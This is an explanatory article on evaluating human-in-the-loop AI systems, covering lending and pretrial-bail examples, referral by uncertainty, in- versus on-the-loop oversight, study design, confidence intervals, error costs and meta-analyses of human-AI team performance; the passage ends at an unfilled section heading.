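# Evaluation metrics for human-in-the-loop AI systems

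## The parts of a human-in-the-loop system and what can be measured in each

In a human-in-the-loop system, a human reviewer can accept, change or reject an AI's output before it takes effect. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, and hospitals use them to read scans. Programmers use them to check what an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) is about to do to their files. Evaluation metrics for these systems measure how well the reviewer and the AI work together, for example how often the final decision is right and how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches.

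Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person had to prevent harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people supply feedback for training. People who only label training data don't review live decisions, so their work needs different measures.

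### One loan from application to outcome

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a lender in Zhejiang, China, whose credit process has all the parts of a human-in-the-loop system. A small-business owner applies for credit, and a customer officer collects financial statements and personal details. An AI model combines these with more than 20,000 variables from credit registers, data vendors and consumption records. It produces a report that recommends approval or rejection, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The application then goes to a randomly chosen loan officer, who talks to the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour. The loan officer makes the final decision and must record the reasons for it and any new information from the meeting. An approved borrower then draws on the credit and either repays it or fails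 to.

The AI's recommendation, scored as if nobody had reviewed it, gives the performance of the AI alone. The officer's step records the time taken, a written reason and whether the recommendation changed. The final decision gives the performance of the team, meaning the AI and the reviewer together. The outcome supplies the correct answer for scoring decisions, though in medicine an expert verdict often does so instead. In lending, the correct answer is known only months later, and it is never known for rejected applicants because they have no loan to repay.

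Another quantity is how the reviewer would have decided without the AI, but the workflow does not produce this by itself. The Zhejiang lender used officers alone from 2016 to 2020, then the AI alone until mid-2023, and has used both together since.

Chen and colleagues measured the officers' contribution as the profit on each loan minus the profit it would have made on the AI's terms, scaled by the amount lent. The average was positive for loans approved in 2024, but the standard deviation was about 6%, so some officers did harm. Officers added more when their notes recorded things that are hard to put in a database, such as family support or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town or were working at peak hours. The measure covers only approved loans, so it leaves out good applicants whom officers wrongly turned away.

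### Advice, approval and referral

The Zhejiang lender uses the AI to advise a person, who makes the decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes this as the dominant arrangement for predictive AI. According to the paper, its weak point is that the reviewer has to tell good advice from bad after seeing it. The paper also examines an alternative in which the person and the AI judge each case separately and a tiebreaker settles their disagreements.

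In an approval arrangement, the AI makes a decision and a person must approve it before it takes effect. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many processed the notices without proper review, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

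Approval and advice both leave the final decision to a person, but they differ in the effort they require. An approver who agrees only has to click, and has more to do only when something looks wrong. AI agents that ask permission before each step use approval, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading closely what they approve. The EDPS concludes that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, which applies to advice as well.

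Under referral, the AI decides most cases and hands the uncertain ones to a person. *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a common pattern in practice. When the AI is trained to choose which cases to hand over, researchers call it "learning to defer". *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this work from Madras and colleagues (2018) to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated the prediction and the decision to hand over as one joint problem.

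A simpler rule uses the model's own uncertainty. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, measure it as entropy. If the model gives probability $p$ to one of two outcomes, then

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when $p$ is 0.5. A threshold of 0.88 would pick out everyone whose predicted chance of repaying lies between roughly 30% and 70%. In the version that Sargeant and colleagues analyse, a person decides every case, and the system withholds its prediction from that person in the uncertain ones.

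When a system refers uncertain cases to human reviewers, applicants from groups about which the model has little data tend to go to slower, unaided review more often than others of similar creditworthiness, because their predictions tend to be less certain. Reviewers also can't correct the AI's high-confidence errors, because those cases never reach them. Even a perfect record on referred cases is therefore no evidence of accuracy on the rest. The EDPS also points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the case to a person.

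### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-on-the-loop system, the AI's outputs take effect by default, and a supervisor watches and occasionally steps in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers probably the clearest test for distinguishing this from a human-in-the-loop system. A person is in the loop if the system can't produce a decision without their action, and on the loop if they can stop or redirect a process that would otherwise run to its end. A computer that acts once the operator approves and one that acts unless the operator objects within a short time are at adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. But the operator's role differs in kind, because the operator is in the loop in the first case and on the loop in the second. One machine can combine both, like a car that needs the driver's approval to change lanes but chooses its route automatically.

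By this test, a person whose signature is required is in the loop, no matter how carelessly they sign. But Baum and Laux say explicitly that rubber-stamping is not oversight. A referral system has a person in the loop only for the cases it refers.

Every case gives a human in the loop a decision that can be scored, while most cases leave no such decision for a supervisor on the loop. A supervisor who watched carefully and saw no reason to act therefore leaves the same record as one who wasn't watching. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, liable to become rubber-stamping when volume is high, while on-the-loop supervision depends on vigilance that fades.

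Papers define "human-in-the-loop" differently, so readers can't reliably infer from the label what a system's reviewers do. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person "in the loop" does the task in place of the AI, while a person "on the loop" reviews the AI's output. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI advises a person, and keeps "human-in-the-loop" for those in which the AI makes most decisions itself.

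### Whose interests, and which measures

Besides the reviewer, two parties have a stake in the result. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a patient or loan applicant. The operator is the organisation that runs the system (the EDPS uses the same word for the reviewer). Their interests can conflict even when the review works well. *Second Opinions*, a study of the American lending platform LendingClub, compared loans to borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and found that human verification led to higher interest rates for borrowers. The increases predicted default beyond what the AI had predicted, so verification gave the lender real information about risk.

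Reviewers also bring loyalties to their decisions. In a European Commission experiment, banking and human-resources professionals followed an AI's advice equally often whether or not it was designed to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). Citing the same research, the EDPS adds that staff tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

No single number serves all of these people, and evaluators usually look at five things.

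- Accuracy is the share of final decisions that match the correct answer.
- Fairness concerns how errors and favourable decisions divide between groups of decision subjects.
- Transparency is the extent to which reviewers and decision subjects can learn how a decision came about, and can use what they learn.
- Satisfaction covers how the people involved experience the process, including their trust in it and the work it costs them.
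- Oversight quality is how well the reviewer corrects the AI's wrong outputs while leaving its right ones alone.

What counts as good oversight depends on what the reviewer is expected to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding standards. The lowest is handover, where a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, where the person must notice inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. The highest is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

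### A lender with 1,000 applications

To illustrate these quantities, a fictional lender receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. In group A, 420 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 200 would. Unlike a real lender, this one has the correct answer for every applicant, including those it rejects.

| | Applicants | AI alone approves | Reviewer alone approves | Team approves |
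|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 420 | 378 | 378 | 394 |
| Group A, would default | 180 | 36 | 66 | 40 |
| Group B, would repay | 200 | 160 | 130 | 148 |
| Group B, would default | 200 | 32 | 42 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 1,000 | 850 (85.0%) | 780 (78.0%) | 852 (85.2%) |
| True positive rate | | 86.8% | 81.9% | 87.4% |
| False positive rate | | 17.9% | 28.4% | 18.4% |

A correct decision is either an approval of someone who would repay or a rejection of someone who would default. The true positive rate is the share of applicants approved among those who would repay. For the AI alone, it is 538 out of 620, or 86.8%. The false positive rate is the share approved among those who would default, which for the AI alone is 68 out of 380, or 17.9%. An evaluation needs both rates because a lender can easily perfect either one by making the other worse. For example, a lender that approved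 everyone would have a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

In this example, a "positive" is an approval, but the convention varies. Sargeant and colleagues treat high risk as the positive result, so their false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender rejects.

The base rate is the share of a population for whom the correct answer is positive. Here it is 70% in group A, 50% in group B and 62% overall, so approving everyone would be right 62% of the time without any skill. The base rate also affects the share of approved applicants who repay, even when error rates are the same. In group A the AI approves 90% of the good applicants and 20% of the bad ones, and 91.3% of the people it approves repay. If it had the same two rates in group B, it would approve 180 good applicants and 40 bad ones, and only 81.8% of them would repay. The AI would be no worse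 at telling good applicants from bad, but a larger share of group B would default.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities behind its decisions match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 70% of the applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. Sargeant and colleagues distinguish this from calibration within groups, which can fail even when the model is well calibrated for the whole population. An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated in either sense. Suppose the AI gave a 99% chance of repaying to everyone it approved and 1% to everyone it rejected. Its decisions would be the same as those in the table, but only 88.8% of the approved applicants would repay, and about a fifth of the rejected ones would have repaid. A reviewer who used those scores to choose which files to read closely would have no reason to choose any, because every decision would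 look nearly certain.

The other table that matters sets the AI's answers against the unaided reviewer's, case by case.

| | Reviewer alone right | Reviewer alone wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| AI wrong | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The reviewer is less accurate than the AI overall but, working alone, correctly decides 80 of the 150 applications the AI gets wrong, which is the reason to have a reviewer. Together they decide 852 of the 1,000 applications correctly, compared with 850 for the AI alone, so the pairing narrowly meets the synergy standard of Gaube and colleagues.

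*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve performance on average. In a loan experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), however, the evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. In an interview for ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026), Lu attributed this to a small number of well-aimed corrections and said that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

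The fictional reviewer changed at least 34 of the AI's decisions, 18 for the better and 16 for the worse. Compared with the AI alone, the team approves 16 more good applicants and 4 more bad ones in group A, and 12 fewer good applicants and 2 fewer bad ones in group B. The reviewer may have changed far more decisions, because a correction and a new mistake in the same row of the table cancel out. The lender would have 852 correct decisions whether the reviewer corrected 18 errors and introduced 16 or corrected 60 and introduced 58, so that total doesn't show how many errors the reviewer corrected or introduced.

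## Setting up the comparison

To evaluate a human-in-the-loop system, researchers compare decisions made by the AI alone, by the reviewer alone and by the team. A study with only two of these three arms can easily mislead. If the fictional lender left out the AI-only arm, it would see accuracy rise from 78.0% to 85.2% when its reviewer got the AI's advice, and would probably call the pairing a success. But the AI alone is right 85.0% of the time, so the lender could have had nearly all of that gain without a reviewer. If the lender instead left out the reviewer-only arm, it would see a gain of 0.2 points from adding a reviewer, but wouldn't know how the advice affected the reviewer's accuracy. If the reviewer were right 90% of the time unaided, the same 85.2% would mean that the advice was making decisions worse.

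Comparing the AI alone with the reviewer alone doesn't predict how well they will do together. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people with an algorithm's advice predicted reoffending more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. A more accurate AI can even make the team perform worse. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which this happened because people struggled to predict how a highly complex model would behave.

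### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer

In a sequential design, the reviewer answers, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. Evaluators get an unaided and an aided decision from the same person on the same case, so they can see which decisions the advice changed and whether the changes were improvements. In a concurrent design, the AI's output is on the screen from the start, and evaluators get only the final decision. If the reviewer approves a good applicant whom the AI also recommended, evaluators can't tell whether the advice made a difference. With a second group of reviewers working without the AI, they could estimate the advice's average effect, but not its effect in a particular case.

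*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Sequential designs are popular because measuring how people revise their answers requires an initial answer given before they see the advice.

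The drawback is that giving a first answer changes the task. A reviewer who has already worked through a file is probably better at spotting a bad recommendation than one who reads the recommendation first, though some reviewers may cling to their first answer. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" as an intervention that improves reliance. It makes people think about a case before they accept advice, and a compulsory first answer may well do the same. Officers at the Zhejiang lender receive the AI's report with the application, so a sequential study could overestimate how many of the AI's errors they catch.

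Laboratory experiments of either kind also simplify the work. In a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), untrained people predicted reoffending relatively well, but they learned straight away whether each prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. Participants also see a few relevant facts about each case, in the same format every time, while a real judge has to find them among police reports and victim statements.

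A field experiment randomly assigns real cases to be reviewed with or without the AI's output. The reviewers have their usual workload and their decisions have real consequences. Because the two groups of cases differ only by chance, any systematic difference in the decisions comes from the AI. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. When the Zhejiang lender changed who made its decisions, for example, its applicants and the economy may have changed too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk-assessment tools, in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

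In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn that field experiments can suffer from contamination, where people in the group without the AI use one anyway, and from spillover, where the AI's effect on one case or person reaches another. For example, a loan officer who has read 500 AI reports may start to judge files without a report the way the AI would. Evaluators can avoid this by randomising officers or whole branches instead of individual applications, but they then need many more officers or branches.

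### What counts as the correct answer

Accuracy also depends on what evaluators take to be the correct answer, and experts can disagree about that. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studies of asylum and immigration cases found extreme differences between judges who had received their cases at random.

Mistakes in the answer key especially distort measures of how well reviewers catch the AI's errors. Suppose that 5% of the fictional lender's answer key were wrong, at random. The AI would appear to make about 185 errors instead of 150, and about 43 of those would actually be correct decisions. A reviewer who rightly accepted those 43 decisions would be scored as having missed 43 errors. Evaluators can limit the problem by having several experts judge each case independently, without seeing the AI's output, and by reporting how often the experts agreed.

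Recorded outcomes can carry past bias. Studies of criminal justice often count a prediction of reoffending as correct if police re-arrested the person. But many crimes go unreported, and the number that police record depends partly on their resources in the area. If an algorithm and a judge share the bias in those records, both will score well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

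In lending and bail, many outcomes are missing. Of the fictional team's 148 wrong decisions, a real lender would see the 70 loans that default but would not learn that the 78 good applicants it rejected would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Rejected applicants may be riskier than approved applicants with the same data, because the reviewer may have rejected them for reasons that aren't in the data, such as an evasive answer in an interview. An evaluation therefore can't safely assume that both groups would have repaid equally often. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, found a partial solution in a court system that assigned cases at random to judges of differing leniency. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed,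 so the researchers could see how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test a range of assumptions.

Judges often weigh things other than risk, such as what punishment a crime deserves, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice. Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail partly because the law in their setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest, which made it fairer to score the decisions as predictions.

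### A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how a randomised trial can get around missing outcomes. The data come from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

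The researchers can see whether people released on a signature commit new crimes, but not whether people given cash bail would have behaved well without it. Let $TN$ be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone who then behaves well, and $FP$ the share in which the judge requires bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Together they make up everyone who would behave well on release. Because of the random assignment, this total is the same in both groups, apart from chance, so

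$$FP_{\text{score shown}} - FP_{\text{score hidden}} = TN_{\text{score hidden}} - TN_{\text{score shown}}$$

The researchers can observe everything on the right-hand side, so they can calculate how much the score changed the rate of needless bail, even though they don't know that rate in either group.

The fictional lender could do the same with 2,000 applications, randomly assigning 1,000 to the reviewer alone and 1,000 to the team. Suppose the results match the earlier table. In the reviewer's half, 508 approved borrowers repay and 108 default. In the team's half, 542 repay and 70 default. Since both halves contain about the same number of good applicants, the team's 34 additional good approvals mean 34 fewer good applicants turned away. With 38 fewer defaults as well, the team makes 72 fewer errors per 1,000 applications. This matches the 7.2-point gap between 78.0% and 85.2%, and the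 lender can calculate it without knowing either percentage.

This works only if showing the AI's output affects the outcome solely through the decision. In Dane County, arrestees must behave the same whether or not the judge saw their score. At the lender, the loan terms would have to stay the same, because a reviewer who offered a lower interest rate after reading the AI's report might change who repays. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decisions in later cases, and they used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

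The data cover 1,891 cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 75.5% when they had, so seeing it changed some decisions. But the share of wrong decisions didn't change significantly, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

No court let the algorithm decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. The difficult cases are the 70, out of 948 hearings with the score shown, in which the algorithm recommended release and the judge required bail. The algorithm was right if the person would have behaved well when released, and otherwise the judge was right. These 70 cases by themselves leave the difference in error rates uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points. The researchers narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial with data about each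 case.

In the version published in 2025, which reports results for new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judges did. The judges' decisions were better if a needless bail order was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the researchers couldn't tell from the data which was better. The same method works for any AI that can be run on the old cases. The researchers also tried Llama 3, an open language model, and found it harsher than the judges, though that result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

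These analyses used about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and a two-year follow-up. Judges released 45% of people with the second-highest score for new crime on a signature when they saw the score, and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all arrestees committed new crimes when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

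Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score predicted risk poorly and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given bail. If so, even perfect predictions could hardly have reduced crime. Evaluators therefore need to measure the accuracy of decisions separately from their consequences. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method counts bail as correct for anyone who would offend after release on a signature, even if they would also have offended after paying bail.

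### How many AI errors a study needs

A study of error-catching can learn only from the cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose the fictional reviewer catches 32 of the AI's 150 errors, or 21%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

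With $n = 150$, the interval runs from about 16% to 29%. If the lender had tested only 100 applications and the reviewer had caught 3 of 15 errors, the interval would run from about 7% to 45%. The lender then couldn't tell a reviewer who misses almost every error from one who catches nearly half.

Collecting enough errors gets harder as AI improves. An AI that is 99% accurate must process about 15,000 cases to make 150 errors. Comparing two ways of working requires even more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new interface raises the share of errors caught from 20% to 30%, a study needs about 290 AI errors in each group. That is roughly 2,000 applications per group for the lender's AI and 29,000 for one that is 99% accurate. If there are too few errors, evaluators can place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among the real cases.

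The lender's accuracy result is also uncertain. The reviewer corrected 32 errors and ended up with 852 right decisions, so they must have introduced 30 new errors. The net gain over the AI alone is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +1.7, so 1,000 applications aren't enough to tell whether this reviewer helps or harms accuracy.

These intervals describe one reviewer, but a lender usually wants to know about its reviewers in general. Decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than independent ones. If each reviewer sees $m$ errors and the correlation between decisions by the same person is $\rho$, the effective number of errors is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten reviewers, 15 errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the 150 errors provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. Adding reviewers therefore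 helps more than giving the same reviewers extra cases.

### Who takes part

Most research on reliance doesn't test the people who would do the job. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowd workers. The experiments averaged about 309 participants, but even a large sample of novices is weak evidence of how loan officers or radiologists would rely on AI. Seven of the experiments also used a simulated AI.

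Even among people doing the same task, ability can vary a lot. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared human judgments of how similar two faces look with those of six facial-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took part, and their scores on a standard face-recognition test varied widely, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). People with higher scores agreed with the AI at least 15% more often, depending on the system, as Roddel (2026) reports in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

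Police often have a person check the matches that a facial recognition system proposes, and Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure that person's ability as well as the AI's. The study measured agreement with the AI, so it doesn't show that strong recognisers catch more of the AI's errors. People who see faces the way the AI does might share some of its mistakes. An evaluator could test each reviewer's unaided ability beforehand and report results by ability as well as on average. The test group should also resemble the people who will do the work, because a trial with the ten best officers would overstate how well the system will perform when fifty ordinary officers use it.

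Testing with real reviewers is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers first test the AI alone, which is fast and cheap. They then test ways for people and the AI to work together, using substitutes for a real team, such as AI models trained to imitate human users. When a system is close to deployment, they test it with real participants. The lender might run its AI on past applications, use simulated officers to choose between three screen layouts, and then test the best layout with its own staff.

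Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated people probably show less bias, fatigue, emotion and variety than real people, and recommend using them only for screening. Fatigue and bias are also likely reasons why reviewers miss errors. A simulated officer who reads the four-hundredth file as carefully as the first would probably catch more errors than a real one, so the lender shouldn't use the simulation to estimate how often real officers catch errors.

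### What to fix before collecting data

Kelly and colleagues give 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI. Many of them cover choices that researchers could otherwise change after seeing the results. Evaluators of a human-in-the-loop system should make these choices in advance and publish them with a date.

- Name the exact version of the AI, its settings and the screen that reviewers will see, and block updates during the study.
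- Define the reviewers the results should apply to, how many will take part, how much training they get and how long they have for each case.
- Choose the design and the unit of randomisation, and decide how to detect reviewers in the unaided arm who use an AI anyway.
- Specify where the correct answers come from, how to settle disagreements between experts, how long to wait for outcomes and what to do about those that never arrive.
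- Estimate how many errors the AI will make, work out how many the study needs and set the number of cases and reviewers accordingly.
- List the main measures, the groups to compare and the analysis, and report each result as a size with an interval. For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.005, much stricter than the usual 0.05.
- Write down the success criterion as a number. The lender might require the team to be at least one percentage point more accurate than both the AI alone and the reviewer alone, with 95% intervals for both differences that exclude zero. A gain of 0.2 points over the AI would then count as a failure, however much the reviewers liked the system.

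## Measuring the accuracy of the final decision

Accuracy measures for a human-in-the-loop system compare the team with each of its members. If $a_R$, $a_{AI}$ and $a_T$ are the shares of correct decisions for the reviewer alone, the AI alone and the team, then

$$\text{gain over the reviewer} = a_T - a_R, \qquad \text{gain over the AI} = a_T - a_{AI}$$

At the fictional lender, the team gains 7.2 percentage points over the reviewer and 0.2 over the AI. A system has complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, if the team beats both the reviewer and the AI. A hospital that must leave diagnoses to doctors mostly needs to know the gain over the reviewer, because it is deciding whether to give them the AI. A lender that could legally automate its decisions also needs to know the gain over the AI.

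### Opportunity, risk and the oracle ceiling

The most a team can gain depends on how often its members make different mistakes. Opportunity is the share of cases in which the unaided reviewer is right and the AI is wrong, and risk is the share in which the reviewer is wrong and the AI is right. At the lender, these are 80 and 150 of the 1,000 applications, or 8% and 15%. The oracle ceiling is the accuracy the team would reach if it always chose the right one of two differing answers:

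$$\text{oracle ceiling} = a_{AI} + \text{opportunity} = 85\% + 8\% = 93\%$$

The team scores 85.2%, so it gains 0.2 of the 8 points available. A team can in principle exceed the ceiling, because a reviewer who reconsiders may reject a wrong answer that both members had given.

The 0.2-point difference is also no evidence that the reviewer improves decisions, because the 32 corrections and 30 spoiled decisions nearly cancel out. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, uses only those 62 changes. If each change were equally likely to correct or spoil a decision, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 30 would occur about 90% of the time. To reach significance at the usual 5% level, the reviewer would have needed about 40 corrections and 22 spoiled decisions.

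Real teams can fall just as far short of the ceiling. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions testing knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Only the people were right on 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), and only the AI was right on 27.9% (the risk), so the ceiling was 77.8%. The best rule for choosing between the two answers by their confidence reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

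The rule failed because it couldn't identify the 8.9%. On the deception questions, the AI was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants weren't experts and the model was far from the strongest available, so specialists working with a better model could get quite different figures. But any team that has to guess which of two answers is right would face the same problem.

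### Errors of unequal cost

Accuracy counts every error equally, but errors are rarely equally harmful. A lender that approves a bad loan can lose much of the principal, while one that rejects a good applicant loses only the profit on the loan. Even if a wrong approval costs five times as much as a wrong rejection, accuracy counts each as one error.

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Total errors | Cost at 5 to 1 |
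|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 68 | 82 | 150 | 422 |
| Reviewer alone | 108 | 112 | 220 | 652 |
| Team | 70 | 78 | 148 | 428 |

The team makes fewer errors than the AI but has a higher weighted error total, because it makes two more serious errors and four fewer minor ones. The totals are equal when a serious error counts exactly twice as much as a minor one. The team's total is higher than the AI's when the ratio is above 2 to 1 and lower when it is below.

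Evaluators often don't know the ratio precisely, and managers may disagree about it, so it helps to report the ratio at which the ranking changes, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for needless bail orders and new crimes. The lender then only has to decide whether a bad loan costs more than twice as much as a lost customer. If it chose an exact ratio after seeing the results, it could decide which option ranks first.

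A system that makes many small errors may also have the same average loss as one that occasionally makes a disastrous error. Evaluators can account for this by setting a limit on the probability of a specified severe event, or on the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and comparing average losses only among systems that stay within the limit.

### What experiments have found on average

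Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that the lender's result is better than average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) searched more than 5,000 papers and found 106 experiments, with 370 effect sizes, that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported all three arms. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version in which AI agents search for papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The two share almost no studies, because *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI and the earlier analysis mostly covers older predictive systems such as the lender's.

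The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality. To pool them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' $g$, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and the factor in brackets corrects a slight upward bias in small samples. If people's accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points.

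| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against humans alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind it | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.53 means the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of people without it. Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes in the update include a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the people added anything.

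The negative averages may be slightly too low. Each experiment measures the human and the AI with some error, and the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck, which makes it a slightly inflated baseline. The positive averages may be too high, since smaller experiments in the update reported larger gains over humans, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

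The AI agents could also have made mistakes. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of their decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers. The human checks were just as small, and the researchers did them themselves. Removing the outliers, 8 of the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone, changes the main result from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

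The averages poorly predict how any particular system will perform, because the results vary so much. The statistic $I^2$ estimates the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 97.7% in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026 for the comparison with the better member, and 93.8% in 2024 and 92.9% in 2026 for the comparison with humans alone.

Relative ability explains part of this variation in the 2024 analysis. When the humans were better than the AI, the team beat both, with a $g$ of 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with a $g$ of −0.54. One set of experiments shows this contrast in two of its three tasks, which all used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.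 People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also be that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. A person who is better than the AI can ignore all its advice and still do as well as the better of the two, and any advice they use well improves the result, while a person who is worse than the AI has to set aside their own judgement most of the time just to match it. The lender's AI is more accurate than its reviewer, so the lender is in the group where the team usually does worse than the AI alone. More organisations will be in this group as AI improves.

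Teams did worse than their better member when choosing between fixed options ($g$ of −0.27), but did better when creating something such as text or images ($g$ of 0.19, not significantly different from zero). In the 2026 update, teams whose members handled different parts of a task came closer to beating both members. These comparisons are between different studies, so they don't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

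### A team that beat both of its members

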